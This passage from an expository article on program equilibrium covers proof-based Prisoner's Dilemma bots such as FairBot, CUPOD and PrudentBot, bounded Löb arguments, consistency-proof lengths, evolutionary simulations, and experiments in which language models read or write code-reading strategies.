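The researchers also changed the wording of the code without changing what it did. OpenAI's o4-mini, the most accurate of the 12 models, judged 88% of the strategies correctly after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the class names. When they replaced almost every name in the code with a meaningless string, its accuracy fell only to 84%. CliqueBot would have rejected all of these altered files. The models were less accurate about strategies that used random numbers, which had also caused problems in 2013.

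However, these predictions concern how a program treats CooperateBot, and Quinn's entry shows that this can reveal little about how it will treat other programs.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to use deception where it helped. In each of ten stages, both models in a pair read the opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, and the new programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs could read each other's current code while they played. The researchers repeated this ten times and traced how much each program used the opponent's code.

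The programs used their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The models soon settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's moves and don't need its code. So the later programs mostly didn't compare code or use it to predict the opponent's behavior.

Instead, the models that wrote the programs analysed the opponent's code. GPT-4o judged the programs from the Prisoner's Dilemma and a second game, and found that only 9.9% of those written after the first stage showed no response to the opponent's previous program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses this division of labour. A language model reads the opponent's code and repeatedly rewrites its own program as the best reply.

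Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also took the opposite approach, telling another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The instructions suggested looking for keywords and patterns in the opponent's code. Independently written programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves across ten 20-round matches. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

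CliqueBots written independently would have defected every time. Comparing code may have helped these programs cooperate, but the experiment can't show how much, because it had no group of programs that ignored the code. The instructions also suggested cooperating at first and playing tit for tat if the code was inconclusive, and two programs that did only this would cooperate in every round without comparing anything.

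### Strategies in plain English

A language model can also apply the conduct test directly, without any program. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) wrote nine strategies in ordinary prose and had Claude Opus 4.6 decide what each would do after reading its opponent's text. The strategies played a dictator game rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum equally or takes all of it. Each strategy played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

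The strategy called Mirror tests the recipient's conduct, sharing if and only if the recipient would share with Mirror. It shared with every strategy except the one that always takes, and all the others shared with it. Mirror came first with 59.06 points. Two strategies tied at 55.62, one that checked whether copies of the recipient would cooperate with each other and one that checked whether the recipient seemed kind.

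All three strategies shared with exactly the same recipients. Mirror finished ahead only because one opponent, a coalition that punishes strategies for being too generous, shared with Mirror and took from the other two. Glass had two other models judge the same matches, and they agreed with Claude on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. But the disagreements included whether the coalition should punish the two strategies that finished behind Mirror.

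When Mirror plays itself, it faces the same circularity as FairBot, because sharing and taking are both consistent with its text. Löb's theorem resolves the circularity for FairBot, and a random number resolves it for ε-grounded FairBot. Nothing in Mirror's text resolves it, and the copies shared because the model judging the game interpreted the text that way. Another judge could apply the same strategy correctly and have both copies take everything.

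## When does the test miss a partner that would cooperate?

FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, but it sometimes mistakenly defects against one that cooperates. If the opponent cooperates regardless of what FairBot does, FairBot gets 4 instead of 3 and the opponent gets 0. If the opponent applies a conduct test too, both may defect and get 1 each instead of 3.

A larger proof budget fixes some of these mistakes but not others, and a few programs cooperate less as their budgets grow.

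### A kinder default that works out worse

CUPOD, FairBot's mirror image, cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Critch and colleagues show that it therefore never exploits anyone. FairBot has the opposite guarantee, that nobody exploits it. CUPOD thus looks nicer than FairBot, and many readers of their paper expected it to reach mutual cooperation more easily.

Two CUPODs with a large budget k defect against each other. Let P be the sentence "CUPOD defects against its copy". If P has a proof of at most k characters, each CUPOD finds it and defects, which makes P true. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem applies to any sentence that would come true in this way, so for large k the proof exists and both programs defect. The theorem leads to whichever action a program takes when its search succeeds, which is cooperation for FairBot and defection for CUPOD.

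Two CUPODs with a budget of ten characters prove nothing, so they cooperate by default. With more computation, they stop cooperating. Their cooperation was never stable, though, because DefectBot would earn 4 against a CUPOD with so small a budget.

Critch and colleagues see this as a warning for human institutions. Two organisations may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If they then become transparent to each other, each may predict that the other will defect, and defect for that reason. Critch and colleagues advise organisations to adopt FairBot-like policies before becoming transparent.

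### Exchanging the two actions

Löb's theorem doesn't settle what happens when FairBot plays CUPOD, because neither program's action has the self-fulfilling form. In 2022 Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, but listed the question as an open problem.

The programs are mirror images, but that doesn't prove they take opposite actions. If they did, FairBot would have to be the one that defects, because it is unexploitable. But as Critch and colleagues pointed out, exchanging the letters C and D in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker, and a proof system might have shorter proofs about one letter than about the other.

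Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap in 2026 with a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It has one symbol for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take any proof in this system and exchange the two action symbols throughout. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic (PA) don't contain the symbols, the rules of logic work the same for any symbol, and the action axiom still holds after the exchange. The result is another valid proof of exactly the same length.
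2. FairBot searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with FairBot. Exchanging the actions turns FairBot into CUPOD, CUPOD into FairBot and "cooperates" into "defects", so the sentence becomes "FairBot defects against CUPOD". This is the sentence that CUPOD tries to prove.
3. By step 1, either both sentences have proofs within the budget or neither does.
4. If both searches succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. That is impossible, because FairBot would have proved something false.
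5. Both searches therefore fail. FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

For step 2, Duclaux and colleagues refer to each program by an expression that contains the action symbols, so that exchanging the two symbols turns FairBot's name into CUPOD's. Sentences of arithmetic normally refer to a program by a code number, which the exchange would leave unchanged.

The result holds for every budget, provided that both programs have the same one:

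| | Budget of ten characters | Very large budget |
|---|---|---|
| **FairBot against FairBot** | both defect: 1, 1 | both cooperate: 3, 3 |
| **CUPOD against CUPOD** | both cooperate: 3, 3 | both defect: 1, 1 |
| **FairBot against CUPOD** | only CUPOD cooperates: 4, 0 | only CUPOD cooperates: 4, 0 |

In the last row, CUPOD cooperates with FairBot, but FairBot fails to detect this no matter how far the two programs search. The theorem doesn't cover unequal budgets or a proof system that treats the actions differently.

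The same argument works for any unexploitable program that plays its own mirror image. The mirror image of CIMCIC is DIMDID, which defects if it proves that its own defection implies the opponent's defection. CIMCIC defects against DIMDID, although DIMDID cooperates with it.

### Cooperation that rests on a failed search

CUPOD cooperates with FairBot only because it fails to find a proof that FairBot defects. To prove that CUPOD cooperates, FairBot would have to prove that none of the texts CUPOD examines is such a proof.

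Duclaux and colleagues isolate this difficulty with a program called CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent's code is exactly CUPOD's. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates, regardless of what its opponent does.

FairBot's code differs from CUPOD's, so CupodTrollBot finds no proof that they are the same and cooperates with FairBot at every budget. FairBot cooperates back only if it finds a proof, within k characters, that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. The difference in code rules out a proof that they are the same only if the proof system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the system cannot in general prove its own consistency.

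When a program's search for a proof of at most k characters fails, there may be no proof within that length that shows what the program does as a result. Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a self-contradicting program, AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k characters that AntiBot defects against AntiBot. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

1. Suppose that such a proof exists. AntiBot finds it and cooperates, so the system has proved something false. A sound system can't do that, so there is no such proof.
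2. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects.
3. If every failed search had a short certificate of this kind, there would be a proof of at most k characters that AntiBot defects. Step 1 has just ruled that out.

Proving that a search failed can thus take more steps than the search itself. But the AntiBot example doesn't show that this happens with CupodTrollBot, and nobody has determined whether FairBot cooperates with it.

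### How long is a proof of consistency?

Whether the test misses such a partner depends on how briefly a proof system can prove that it has no short contradictions. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so if the system had one a little shorter than k characters, a few more lines would turn it into a "proof" that FairBot's code is CUPOD's. CupodTrollBot would find this proof and defect. So a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates with FairBot is also, apart from a few lines, a proof that the system has no contradiction of up to about k characters.

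Con(n) is the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system like PA cannot prove Con(n) for all n at once, but it can prove Con(n) for any particular n by checking every candidate proof. Freund and Pakhomov (2017) note in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* that the number of candidates grows exponentially with n.

Much shorter proofs of Con(n) exist, with a number of symbols polynomial in n. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) recounts that Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether such proofs existed. Friedman also showed that any proof of Con(n) needs at least n^c symbols, for some constant c above zero. Logicians have raised this lower bound to roughly n/log² n for proof systems with a rule for naming an object that is known to exist.

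CupodTrollBot's case falls between these limits. FairBot needs a proof of Con(k), or of something close to it, in about k symbols, and Duclaux and colleagues say it is still unknown whether one exists. If one does and FairBot's own proof fits, both programs cooperate and earn 3. If FairBot's proof doesn't fit, FairBot defects and earns 4, and CupodTrollBot gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues assume by convention that it doesn't fit, then repeat their analysis with the opposite assumption.

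Raising FairBot's budget alone helps. A polynomial number of symbols is enough for the consistency proof, so FairBot can complete it if its budget is a suitable polynomial in CupodTrollBot's. If that polynomial were n², FairBot would need a budget of about a trillion characters when CupodTrollBot's is a million. Raising both budgets together doesn't obviously help, because FairBot then has to prove that a longer search fails.

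Having a larger search budget than the opponent doesn't help against DBot, which Duclaux and colleagues took from the 2013 LessWrong tournament. DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and returns the opposite action, so it cooperates with programs that defect against DefectBot, including FairBot. But FairBot defects against DefectBot because its search fails. It would need to certify that failure within the same budget that the search uses up, and raising the budget lengthens the search too.

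PrudentBot's check on how its opponent treats DefectBot has the same problem when proofs have a length limit. Without a limit, PrudentBot can do this check in PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues' bounded version uses one system and one budget for both searches. Whether it cooperates with FairBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on the unsolved question about short proofs. A version with a much larger budget for the second search might avoid this problem.

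Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among their twelve main programs. The other nine all depend on whether a certificate of failure fits within the budget.

The budget FairBot needs also depends on the opponent's axioms. If CupodTrollBot searched in PA+1 while FairBot still used PA, FairBot would have to prove in PA that PA+1 has no short contradiction. Pudlák conjectures that no polynomial number of symbols is enough for this. Proving the conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP, so it is unlikely to be easy. Freund and Pakhomov show that polynomial proofs do exist if the opponent's extra axiom is a weaker statement called slow consistency. FairBot might therefore need a moderately larger budget against one opponent and an astronomically larger one against another that searches no further but assumes more.

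### Cooperation that is hard to read

FairBot can also miss a cooperative opponent that does not search for proofs. Critch and colleagues say that FairBot rewards only *legible* cooperation, meaning cooperation it can verify within its budget. An opponent made of "spaghetti code", which is too tangled to analyse efficiently, gets no reward even if it cooperates.

Even a short program can be too tangled for FairBot to prove that it cooperates. For example, a program might start with a fixed number, scramble its digits a billion times by some complicated rule, and cooperate unless the result is exactly zero. It almost certainly cooperates with everybody. But any proof of this may have to be nearly as long as writing out all billion steps, in which case a FairBot limited to proofs of a million characters would defect. ε-grounded FairBot would run the program and get cooperation as the output.

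If the result isn't zero, the scrambling program is equivalent to CooperateBot, but FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and not with the scrambler. Barasz and colleagues' theorem about equivalent opponents doesn't rule this out, because it assumes an unlimited search. When the search is limited, the way the opponent's code is written can affect whether FairBot cooperates.

This problem is much milder than CliqueBot's. Changing a comment from "Monday" to "Tuesday" hardly affects the length of a proof, so it matters only if the proof was already close to FairBot's length limit. If that limit is raised enough to fit all billion steps, FairBot cooperates with the scrambler, whereas CliqueBot would reject the Tuesday file however much computing time it had.

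CliqueBot's advantage is that comparing text takes very little computation. If its file has a thousand characters, it makes at most a thousand comparisons, and it doesn't need to analyse what the code does. If somebody added the billion scrambling steps to CliqueBot, its copies would still recognise one another, but a FairBot would have to find or receive a proof about the same code.

A program could compare the texts first and search for a proof only if they differ. Two copies would then cooperate at once, even with a proof budget of ten characters. The program would still be unexploitable, because an exact copy is sure to cooperate back. The comparison doesn't help programs with different texts, which still depend on the proof search.

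Those strangers do have a reason to write programs that FairBot can verify. A player whose cooperative program FairBot can't verify gets 0 against it, but would get 3 by submitting one it can. FairBot also cooperates with programs that reward legible cooperation, so Critch and colleagues suggest that its presence could encourage other players to reward legibility. They leave open under what conditions a whole population would come to do so.

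### An opponent that no budget can verify

Even a FairBot with no limit on its search misses some opponents. Barasz and colleagues define a family of programs called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. They use the systems PA+1, PA+2 and so on, each of which adds the axiom that the system before it is consistent. WaitFairBot cooperates if two conditions hold:

- PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates with WaitFairBot.
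- PA+K is consistent.

Almost all mathematicians would accept that the second condition is true, and if it is, it doesn't change what WaitFairBot does once it has its proof. But it limits what other programs can prove about WaitFairBot. PA can't prove that PA+K is consistent, so a FairBot that uses PA never finds a proof that WaitFairBot cooperates, and it defects. WaitFairBot therefore finds no proof that FairBot cooperates, so it defects too, and both earn 1.

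The level-by-level calculation used for FairBot's other matches, where "provable" means true at every deeper level, also shows what goes wrong here. WaitFairBot's second condition is false at levels 0 to K, so it defects at those levels, just as DefectBot does. The table compares a FairBot that uses PA with one that uses PA+3, for K = 2.

| Level, counting up from the deepest | FairBot using PA | FairBot using PA+3 |
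|---|---|---|
| 0 | only FairBot cooperates | only FairBot cooperates |
| 1 and 2 | both defect | only FairBot cooperates |
| 3 and above | both defect | both cooperate |

WaitFairBot could start to cooperate at level 3, but by then the FairBot that uses PA is already defecting. The FairBot that uses PA+3 is still cooperating, because PA+3 ignores the levels at which WaitFairBot looks like DefectBot.

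Stronger axioms therefore succeed where a larger budget can't, but only against some WaitFairBots. For example, the FairBot that uses PA+3 would fail against the WaitFairBot with K = 3. FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents, and Barasz and colleagues state that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. To cooperate mutually with every WaitFairBot, a modal agent would have to cooperate with DefectBot too, and it would lose far more than it gained.

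We have little reason to expect to meet a WaitFairBot in practice. PA+K cannot prove its own consistency, so even two copies of WaitFairBot defect against each other.

### When the program tests "if I do this, you do that"

Critch and colleagues designed DIMCID to pre-empt exploitation by defecting if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's defection. Their Example 5.3(a), which Duclaux and colleagues corrected, concerned only DIMCID's match with CooperateBot, but the proof behind the correction applies to every opponent.

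Let p be "DIMCID defects against this opponent" and q be "the opponent defects against DIMCID". DIMCID looks for a proof of "if not p, then q", which is logically equivalent to "p or q".

1. A short proof of p also gives a short proof of "p or q".
2. If "p or q" has a proof within the budget, DIMCID finds it and defects, so p is true.
3. A short proof of p would therefore make p true. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, p is true whenever the budget is large enough.

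The argument never uses q, so it holds whatever the opponent does. With a tiny budget, DIMCID proves nothing and cooperates with everyone, like CooperateBot. More computation causes the failure, because DIMCID acts like DefectBot once its budget is large enough for the opponent in question.

The proof also settles another open problem from 2022, what happens when FairBot plays DIMCID. DIMCID defects for all large budgets, so FairBot can't prove that DIMCID cooperates, and both earn 1.

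CIMCIC avoids this trap even though it tests a very similar conditional, "if I cooperate, you cooperate". A proof that CIMCIC defects could be extended by a few lines to prove this conditional, because its "if" part would be false. CIMCIC would then cooperate, contradicting the proof, unless the extra lines pushed the proof over the budget.

This makes it hard to determine what happens when CIMCIC plays CUPOD. Critch and colleagues could rule out only one of the four outcomes, the one in which CUPOD defects against a cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues show which proofs would produce each of the others when the budget is large:

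| Does CIMCIC prove its conditional? | Does CUPOD prove that CIMCIC defects? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | both cooperate |
| no | yes | both defect |
| no | no | only CUPOD cooperates |

Either search can succeed only if the proof system has a proof, only about k symbols long, of its own consistency up to about k symbols, as in the match between FairBot and CupodTrollBot. If no such proof exists, CIMCIC, like FairBot, defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. Swapping cooperation and defection can't settle the question this time, because the swap doesn't turn CIMCIC and CUPOD into each other.

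## Is cooperating with me enough to earn my cooperation?

CooperateBot cooperates with everybody, so FairBot proves that CooperateBot will cooperate with it, cooperates back and earns 3 points. FairBot could have earned 4 by defecting, because CooperateBot would have cooperated anyway. Barasz and colleagues say that FairBot "wastes utility" by cooperating, and they designed PrudentBot to collect the extra point. Whether FairBot is making a mistake depends on what kind of thing a CooperateBot is likely to be.

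### Repaying a cold virus

Barasz and colleagues expected some readers to see FairBot's generosity towards a trusting opponent as a virtue. They reply with an example they admit is facetious. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out. Left to yourself, you would stay at home and infect nobody. But the virus has a "choice" too. It could mutate and make you so ill that you went to hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting an outbreak, though it almost certainly won't mutate in this way.

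A mild virus and its host are formally in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the virus as CooperateBot. The virus benefits you by staying mild, and you could benefit it in return by going out and infecting your friends, but hardly anybody would feel obliged to do so.

Things in the world don't come labelled as agents or non-agents, and with a little imagination almost anything harmless can count as a CooperateBot. A player who cooperated in return with all of them would be making sacrifices for viruses. Barasz and colleagues add, however, that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

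They also point out that a person who cared about viruses as much as about friends would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The same is true of a player who feels kindly enough towards a program or its author. Cooperating lowers a player's score by 1 point and raises the opponent's by 3, so anyone who values the opponent's points more than a third as much as their own will cooperate whatever the opponent does. The payoffs are supposed to include such feelings already, and if they do, a player facing a real CooperateBot prefers defecting for 4 points to cooperating for 3.

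### CooperateBot as bait

A better argument for FairBot's generosity is that the CooperateBot may be a trap. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says he would defect against a rock that happened to have "cooperate" written on it. But he would suspect that "something funny is going on" if somebody who knew the literature submitted a CooperateBot.

For example, player 2 might write a ladder of programs with CooperateBot as the bottom rung. Rung 1 cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, rung 2 cooperates if its opponent cooperates with rung 1, and so on. Player 2 then submits a rung at random. If player 1's program defects against CooperateBot, it gains a point when player 2 submits CooperateBot but loses rung 1's cooperation when player 2 submits rung 1.

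Oesterheld doesn't give odds for the rungs, but some that work are easy to find. If player 2 stops at CooperateBot with probability ε, and otherwise goes up a rung and repeats the draw, each rung is 1 − ε times as likely as the one below it. Defecting against any rung gains 1 point if that rung comes up and loses 3 if the next one does, so cooperating is better when 3(1 − ε) > 1, or ε < 2/3. The same condition applies to ε-grounded FairBot, which goes through a similar chain inside one program.

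With ε = 0.1, player 2 submits CooperateBot in 10% of games and rung 1 in 9%. Defecting against CooperateBot then gains 0.1 points on average but loses 0.27. PrudentBot would do much worse, averaging 1.3 points. It earns 4 from CooperateBot, but rung 1 defects against it, so PrudentBot defects against rung 1, so rung 2 defects against PrudentBot, and so on up the ladder. A FairBot with an unlimited search cooperates with every rung and earns 3.

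Rung 1 isn't far-fetched. The announcement of the 2013 LessWrong tournament included a program of this kind as its sample entry. Quinn's entry did well in the reruns partly because it cooperated with CooperateBot.

However, three people submitted plain CooperateBots to that tournament, with no ladder behind them. Oesterheld guesses that perhaps 30% of the programs in such a tournament fundamentally don't work, and he thinks an entrant should mostly try to exploit them. He imagines a tournament that tells each program who wrote its opponent, so that programs could be careful with an expert's CooperateBot and exploit a beginner's. Filan worries that people would write this check in different ways and that some would get it wrong. The extra code would also make it harder for a FairBot to prove anything about the program.

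Tit for tat cooperates with CooperateBot too, and it still has a good reputation. But in a repeated game, a suspicious player can defect once, say in round 20, to see whether the opponent reacts. A one-shot game has no extra round for such a test, so the program has to learn what it can from the opponent's code.

### PrudentBot's second proof

PrudentBot cooperates if both of these searches succeed, and otherwise defects:

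1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable, just as it does for FairBot. The second excludes CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot.

PrudentBot's second search uses PA+1 because FairBot, like CIMCIC, defects against DefectBot only if PA is consistent, which PA+1 assumes and PA cannot prove. If PrudentBot ran both searches in PA, it could never confirm that FairBot or a copy of itself defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against both opponents. With PA+1, the second search succeeds for both, and PA can prove that it does, so Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation as it does for two FairBots.

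Barasz and colleagues note that using a system stronger than PA+1 for PrudentBot's second proof search lets it cooperate with more programs without making it less safe. Suppose one player's PrudentBot uses PA and PA+1, while the other's uses PA+1 and PA+2. The second program defects against DefectBot only if PA+1 is consistent. The first program can't verify this, because PA+1 can't prove its own consistency, so both defect and earn 1. If the first program had used PA+2 for its second search, they would have cooperated.

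These versions all have an unlimited search. In 2022, Critch and colleagues asked for a version with a proof budget. Duclaux and colleagues wrote one and worked out how it fares against 14 programs, including itself. The results depend on the open question about short consistency proofs. If the proofs it needs don't fit within the budget, it defects in all 14 matches. Even then, it does better than DefectBot, because CUPOD and two of the other programs cooperate with it but defect against DefectBot. If the proofs do fit, it cooperates with FairBot, CIMCIC, a copy of itself and one program that simulates its opponents.

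PrudentBot also cooperates with some programs it could easily exploit. Suppose a program defects against DefectBot's exact text and cooperates with everybody else. It is nearly as exploitable as CooperateBot, since anybody can take advantage of it with a reworded DefectBot. But it passes both of PrudentBot's tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with it and misses the extra point it would get by defecting. Oesterheld calls the DefectBot test "hacky" for this sort of reason. A player wants to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if the player defected, and the opponent's treatment of DefectBot is only a clue to that.

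### Two cooperators that look the same from here

Barasz and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.10 that if a modal agent with an empty list of simpler programs reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Agents of this kind act only on what PA can prove about the opponent's action towards them. So for this large class of programs, no cleverer question about how the opponent treats me can replace the use of DefectBot.

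Call the program X, and suppose that X and FairBot cooperate with each other.

1. FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof, so PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot.
2. PA can check that proof, and FairBot's code makes FairBot cooperate whenever such a proof exists. So PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X.
3. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X, since CooperateBot cooperates with everybody.
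4. X's rule has only one input, the sentence "my opponent cooperates with me". PA proves this sentence for both opponents, so it also proves that the two versions of the sentence are equivalent. Anything PA can prove using one version, it can prove using the other.
5. X therefore acts the same way in both matches. It cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot.

FairBot's cooperation depends on what X does and CooperateBot's doesn't, but X can't detect this difference because both provably cooperate with it. To tell them apart, a program must check how the opponent treats a third party, as PrudentBot does, or examine the wording of the opponent's code. How an opponent treats others doesn't affect whether I am safe with it, but I need that information if I want the fourth point.

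The theorem also rules out an idea that Filan and Oesterheld discuss in the interview, a program that first searches for a proof of "if I defect, my opponent cooperates". If it finds one, it defects, and otherwise it behaves like FairBot. This program defects against CooperateBot, as intended, and Oesterheld at first thinks it may "just work", but then suspects a problem with incompleteness.

The problem is fatal, at least with an unlimited search. Suppose PA proved that this program cooperates with FairBot. Then "if I defect, FairBot cooperates" would have a false first half, so PA would prove that too. The program would find the proof and defect, and PA would have proved something false. So PA has no proof that the program cooperates, and FairBot defects. Two copies of the program defect against each other for the same reason. (Theorem 4.10 covers this case because Barasz and colleagues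 also show that letting a modal agent refer to its own action adds nothing to what it can do.)

### TrollBot

Other people's programs can also base their choices on how an opponent treats third parties, and they may not reward the same conduct. TrollBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. The table shows four programs' payoffs against TrollBot and the two simplest opponents.

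| | against TrollBot | against DefectBot | against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **FairBot** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The best reply to TrollBot is a program that cooperates with DefectBot and defects against TrollBot, which earns 4. But that program earns 0 against DefectBot. The best reply to DefectBot is to defect, but TrollBot defects against any program that does this, so the program earns at most 1 against TrollBot. No program can therefore do as well as possible against both opponents, so none can do so against every opponent.

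Barasz and colleagues argue more generally that for any program X, somebody can write an opponent that defects against X's exact text and cooperates with every other program. X earns at most 1 against this opponent, while DefectBot earns 4.

The problem remains even if all the programs are modal agents, which ignore wording, so it would not help to exclude that opponent as unfair for punishing X's wording. If two modal agents act differently against even one modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For instance, FairBot and PrudentBot act differently against CooperateBot, and a proof-based version of rung 1 would reward FairBot for this and punish PrudentBot. JustBot and WaitFairBot are further obstacles to defining a best modal agent, and Barasz and colleagues leave open whether any useful definition exists.

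They still consider PrudentBot "good enough" for the opponents it is likely to meet. Some opponents, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, act without predicting anybody, and others, like FairBot, respond to predictions. They don't expect a TrollBot to arise naturally. Their argument is convincing for opponents like viruses and rocks, but less so for a tournament, where other entrants may be testing how a program treats CooperateBot.

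### Can CooperateBots creep in?

Readers on LessWrong raised a different objection to FairBot's generosity, about populations whose players change their programs over time. A CliqueBot equilibrium is *strict*, meaning that a player who switches to any other program earns at most 1 instead of 3. A new program therefore dies out in a population of identical CliqueBots.

A FairBot equilibrium isn't strict, because a player who switches to CooperateBot still earns 3. CooperateBots can therefore accumulate by chance. Let c be their share of a population that otherwise consists of FairBots. A DefectBot that joins earns 4 from each CooperateBot and 1 from each FairBot, an average of 4c + (1 − c) = 1 + 3c. Everybody else earns about 3. DefectBot does better once c is above 2/3, and according to the objection the population then moves to universal defection.

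The first half of this argument is right, and it is stronger if running FairBot's proof search lowers its players' payoffs. CooperateBot then gets a slightly higher payoff than FairBot, so it doesn't need luck to spread.

The second half is weaker. Let d be the share of DefectBots once they have arrived. The average payoffs are:

| Program | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 − 3d |
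| **FairBot** | 3 − 2d |
| **DefectBot** | 1 + 3c |

FairBot does better than CooperateBot whenever there are any DefectBots, because they can't exploit it. It also does better than DefectBot whenever there are more than half as many FairBots as CooperateBots. When DefectBots spread, the ratio of FairBots to CooperateBots rises until there are too few CooperateBots to exploit and the DefectBots decline.

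Suppose the population is 75% CooperateBots, 24% FairBots and 1% DefectBots. DefectBots earn 3.25, FairBots 2.98 and CooperateBots 2.97. If programs spread in proportion to what they earn, the DefectBots spread at first, but the FairBots eventually overtake them and cooperation returns. FairBots can also invade a population of only DefectBots, because a FairBot earns 1 against each DefectBot, the same as DefectBots earn against one another, and 3 against another FairBot.

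Cooperation does collapse if the FairBots disappear before the DefectBots arrive. This could easily happen by chance in a population of 98 CooperateBots and two FairBots. DefectBots would then take over until somebody reintroduced FairBot. So the objection is a good reason to expect occasional collapses, but not necessarily permanent ones.

Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots might drive out CooperateBots and so make it harder for DefectBots to survive. The payoffs support this. If a share p of the population uses PrudentBot and nobody uses DefectBot, CooperateBots earn 3 − 3p, FairBots earn 3 and PrudentBots earn 3 + c, so the share of CooperateBots shrinks as long as any PrudentBots remain.

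But FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other, so FairBots can drift into a population of PrudentBots, just as CooperateBots drift into a population of FairBots. If the last PrudentBot disappears, CooperateBots can spread again. Critch and colleagues also want the payoffs to include a penalty for PrudentBot's additional search. If that penalty were 0.05 points, PrudentBot would earn less than FairBot whenever CooperateBots made up less than 5% of the population, so PrudentBot would lose its advantage by driving out the CooperateBots.

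### Eight programs in competition

Duclaux and colleagues studied which programs survive when eight of them compete. Five are CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot, CUPOD and DBot, which cooperates with programs that defect against DefectBot. The other three also simulate their opponents:

- TitForTatBot is rung 1 of the ladder and cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot.
- OBot cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
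- EBot cooperates if the opponent defects against DefectBot and also cooperates with either CooperateBot or EBot.

In the study, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Each payoff is one point lower than Oesterheld's, but this doesn't change which program does better. The table uses Oesterheld's scale and shows what the row program earns against the column program when the proof budgets are large.

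| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | FairBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **DBot** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **OBot** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **EBot** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
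| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **CUPOD** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

FairBot's matches with DBot and EBot depend on the consistency question. If the short proofs exist, both players earn 3 in those matches.

The columns show which populations a newcomer can invade. DefectBot, DBot and EBot each earn 4 against CooperateBot, so any of them can invade a population of CooperateBots. OBot can invade a population of TitForTatBots. No bot in the table earns more than 3 against FairBot.

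If players can choose only from these eight programs, the equilibria fall into three groups. In one group, everybody defects, choosing either DefectBot alone or DefectBot mixed with OBot, where OBot has probability at most 1/3. Another is a single equilibrium in which each player chooses CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. In this equilibrium, both players cooperate in 11 out of 18 matches, and each player earns 2.5 on average.

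In the third group everybody cooperates, using FairBot alone or mixed with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. The payoff table limits these mixtures. Let c and t be the shares of CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, with FairBot making up the rest. DefectBot earns 1 + 3c, so c can be at most 2/3. OBot earns 1 + 2c + 3t, so 2c + 3t can be at most 2. Together these limits leave FairBot with at least a ninth of the population, and it is the only program present in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

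To see which equilibrium a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues started 1,000 simulated populations with random shares of the eight programs. A program's share grew whenever the program earned more than the population average. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. FairBot survived in every one, with a final share between 15% and 100%. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot both survived in 955 of them.

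They repeated this with other sets of programs, and with the opposite assumption about consistency proofs:

| Programs | Populations reaching full cooperation |
|---|---|
| Seven: the eight without CUPOD | 100% |
| The original eight | 100% |
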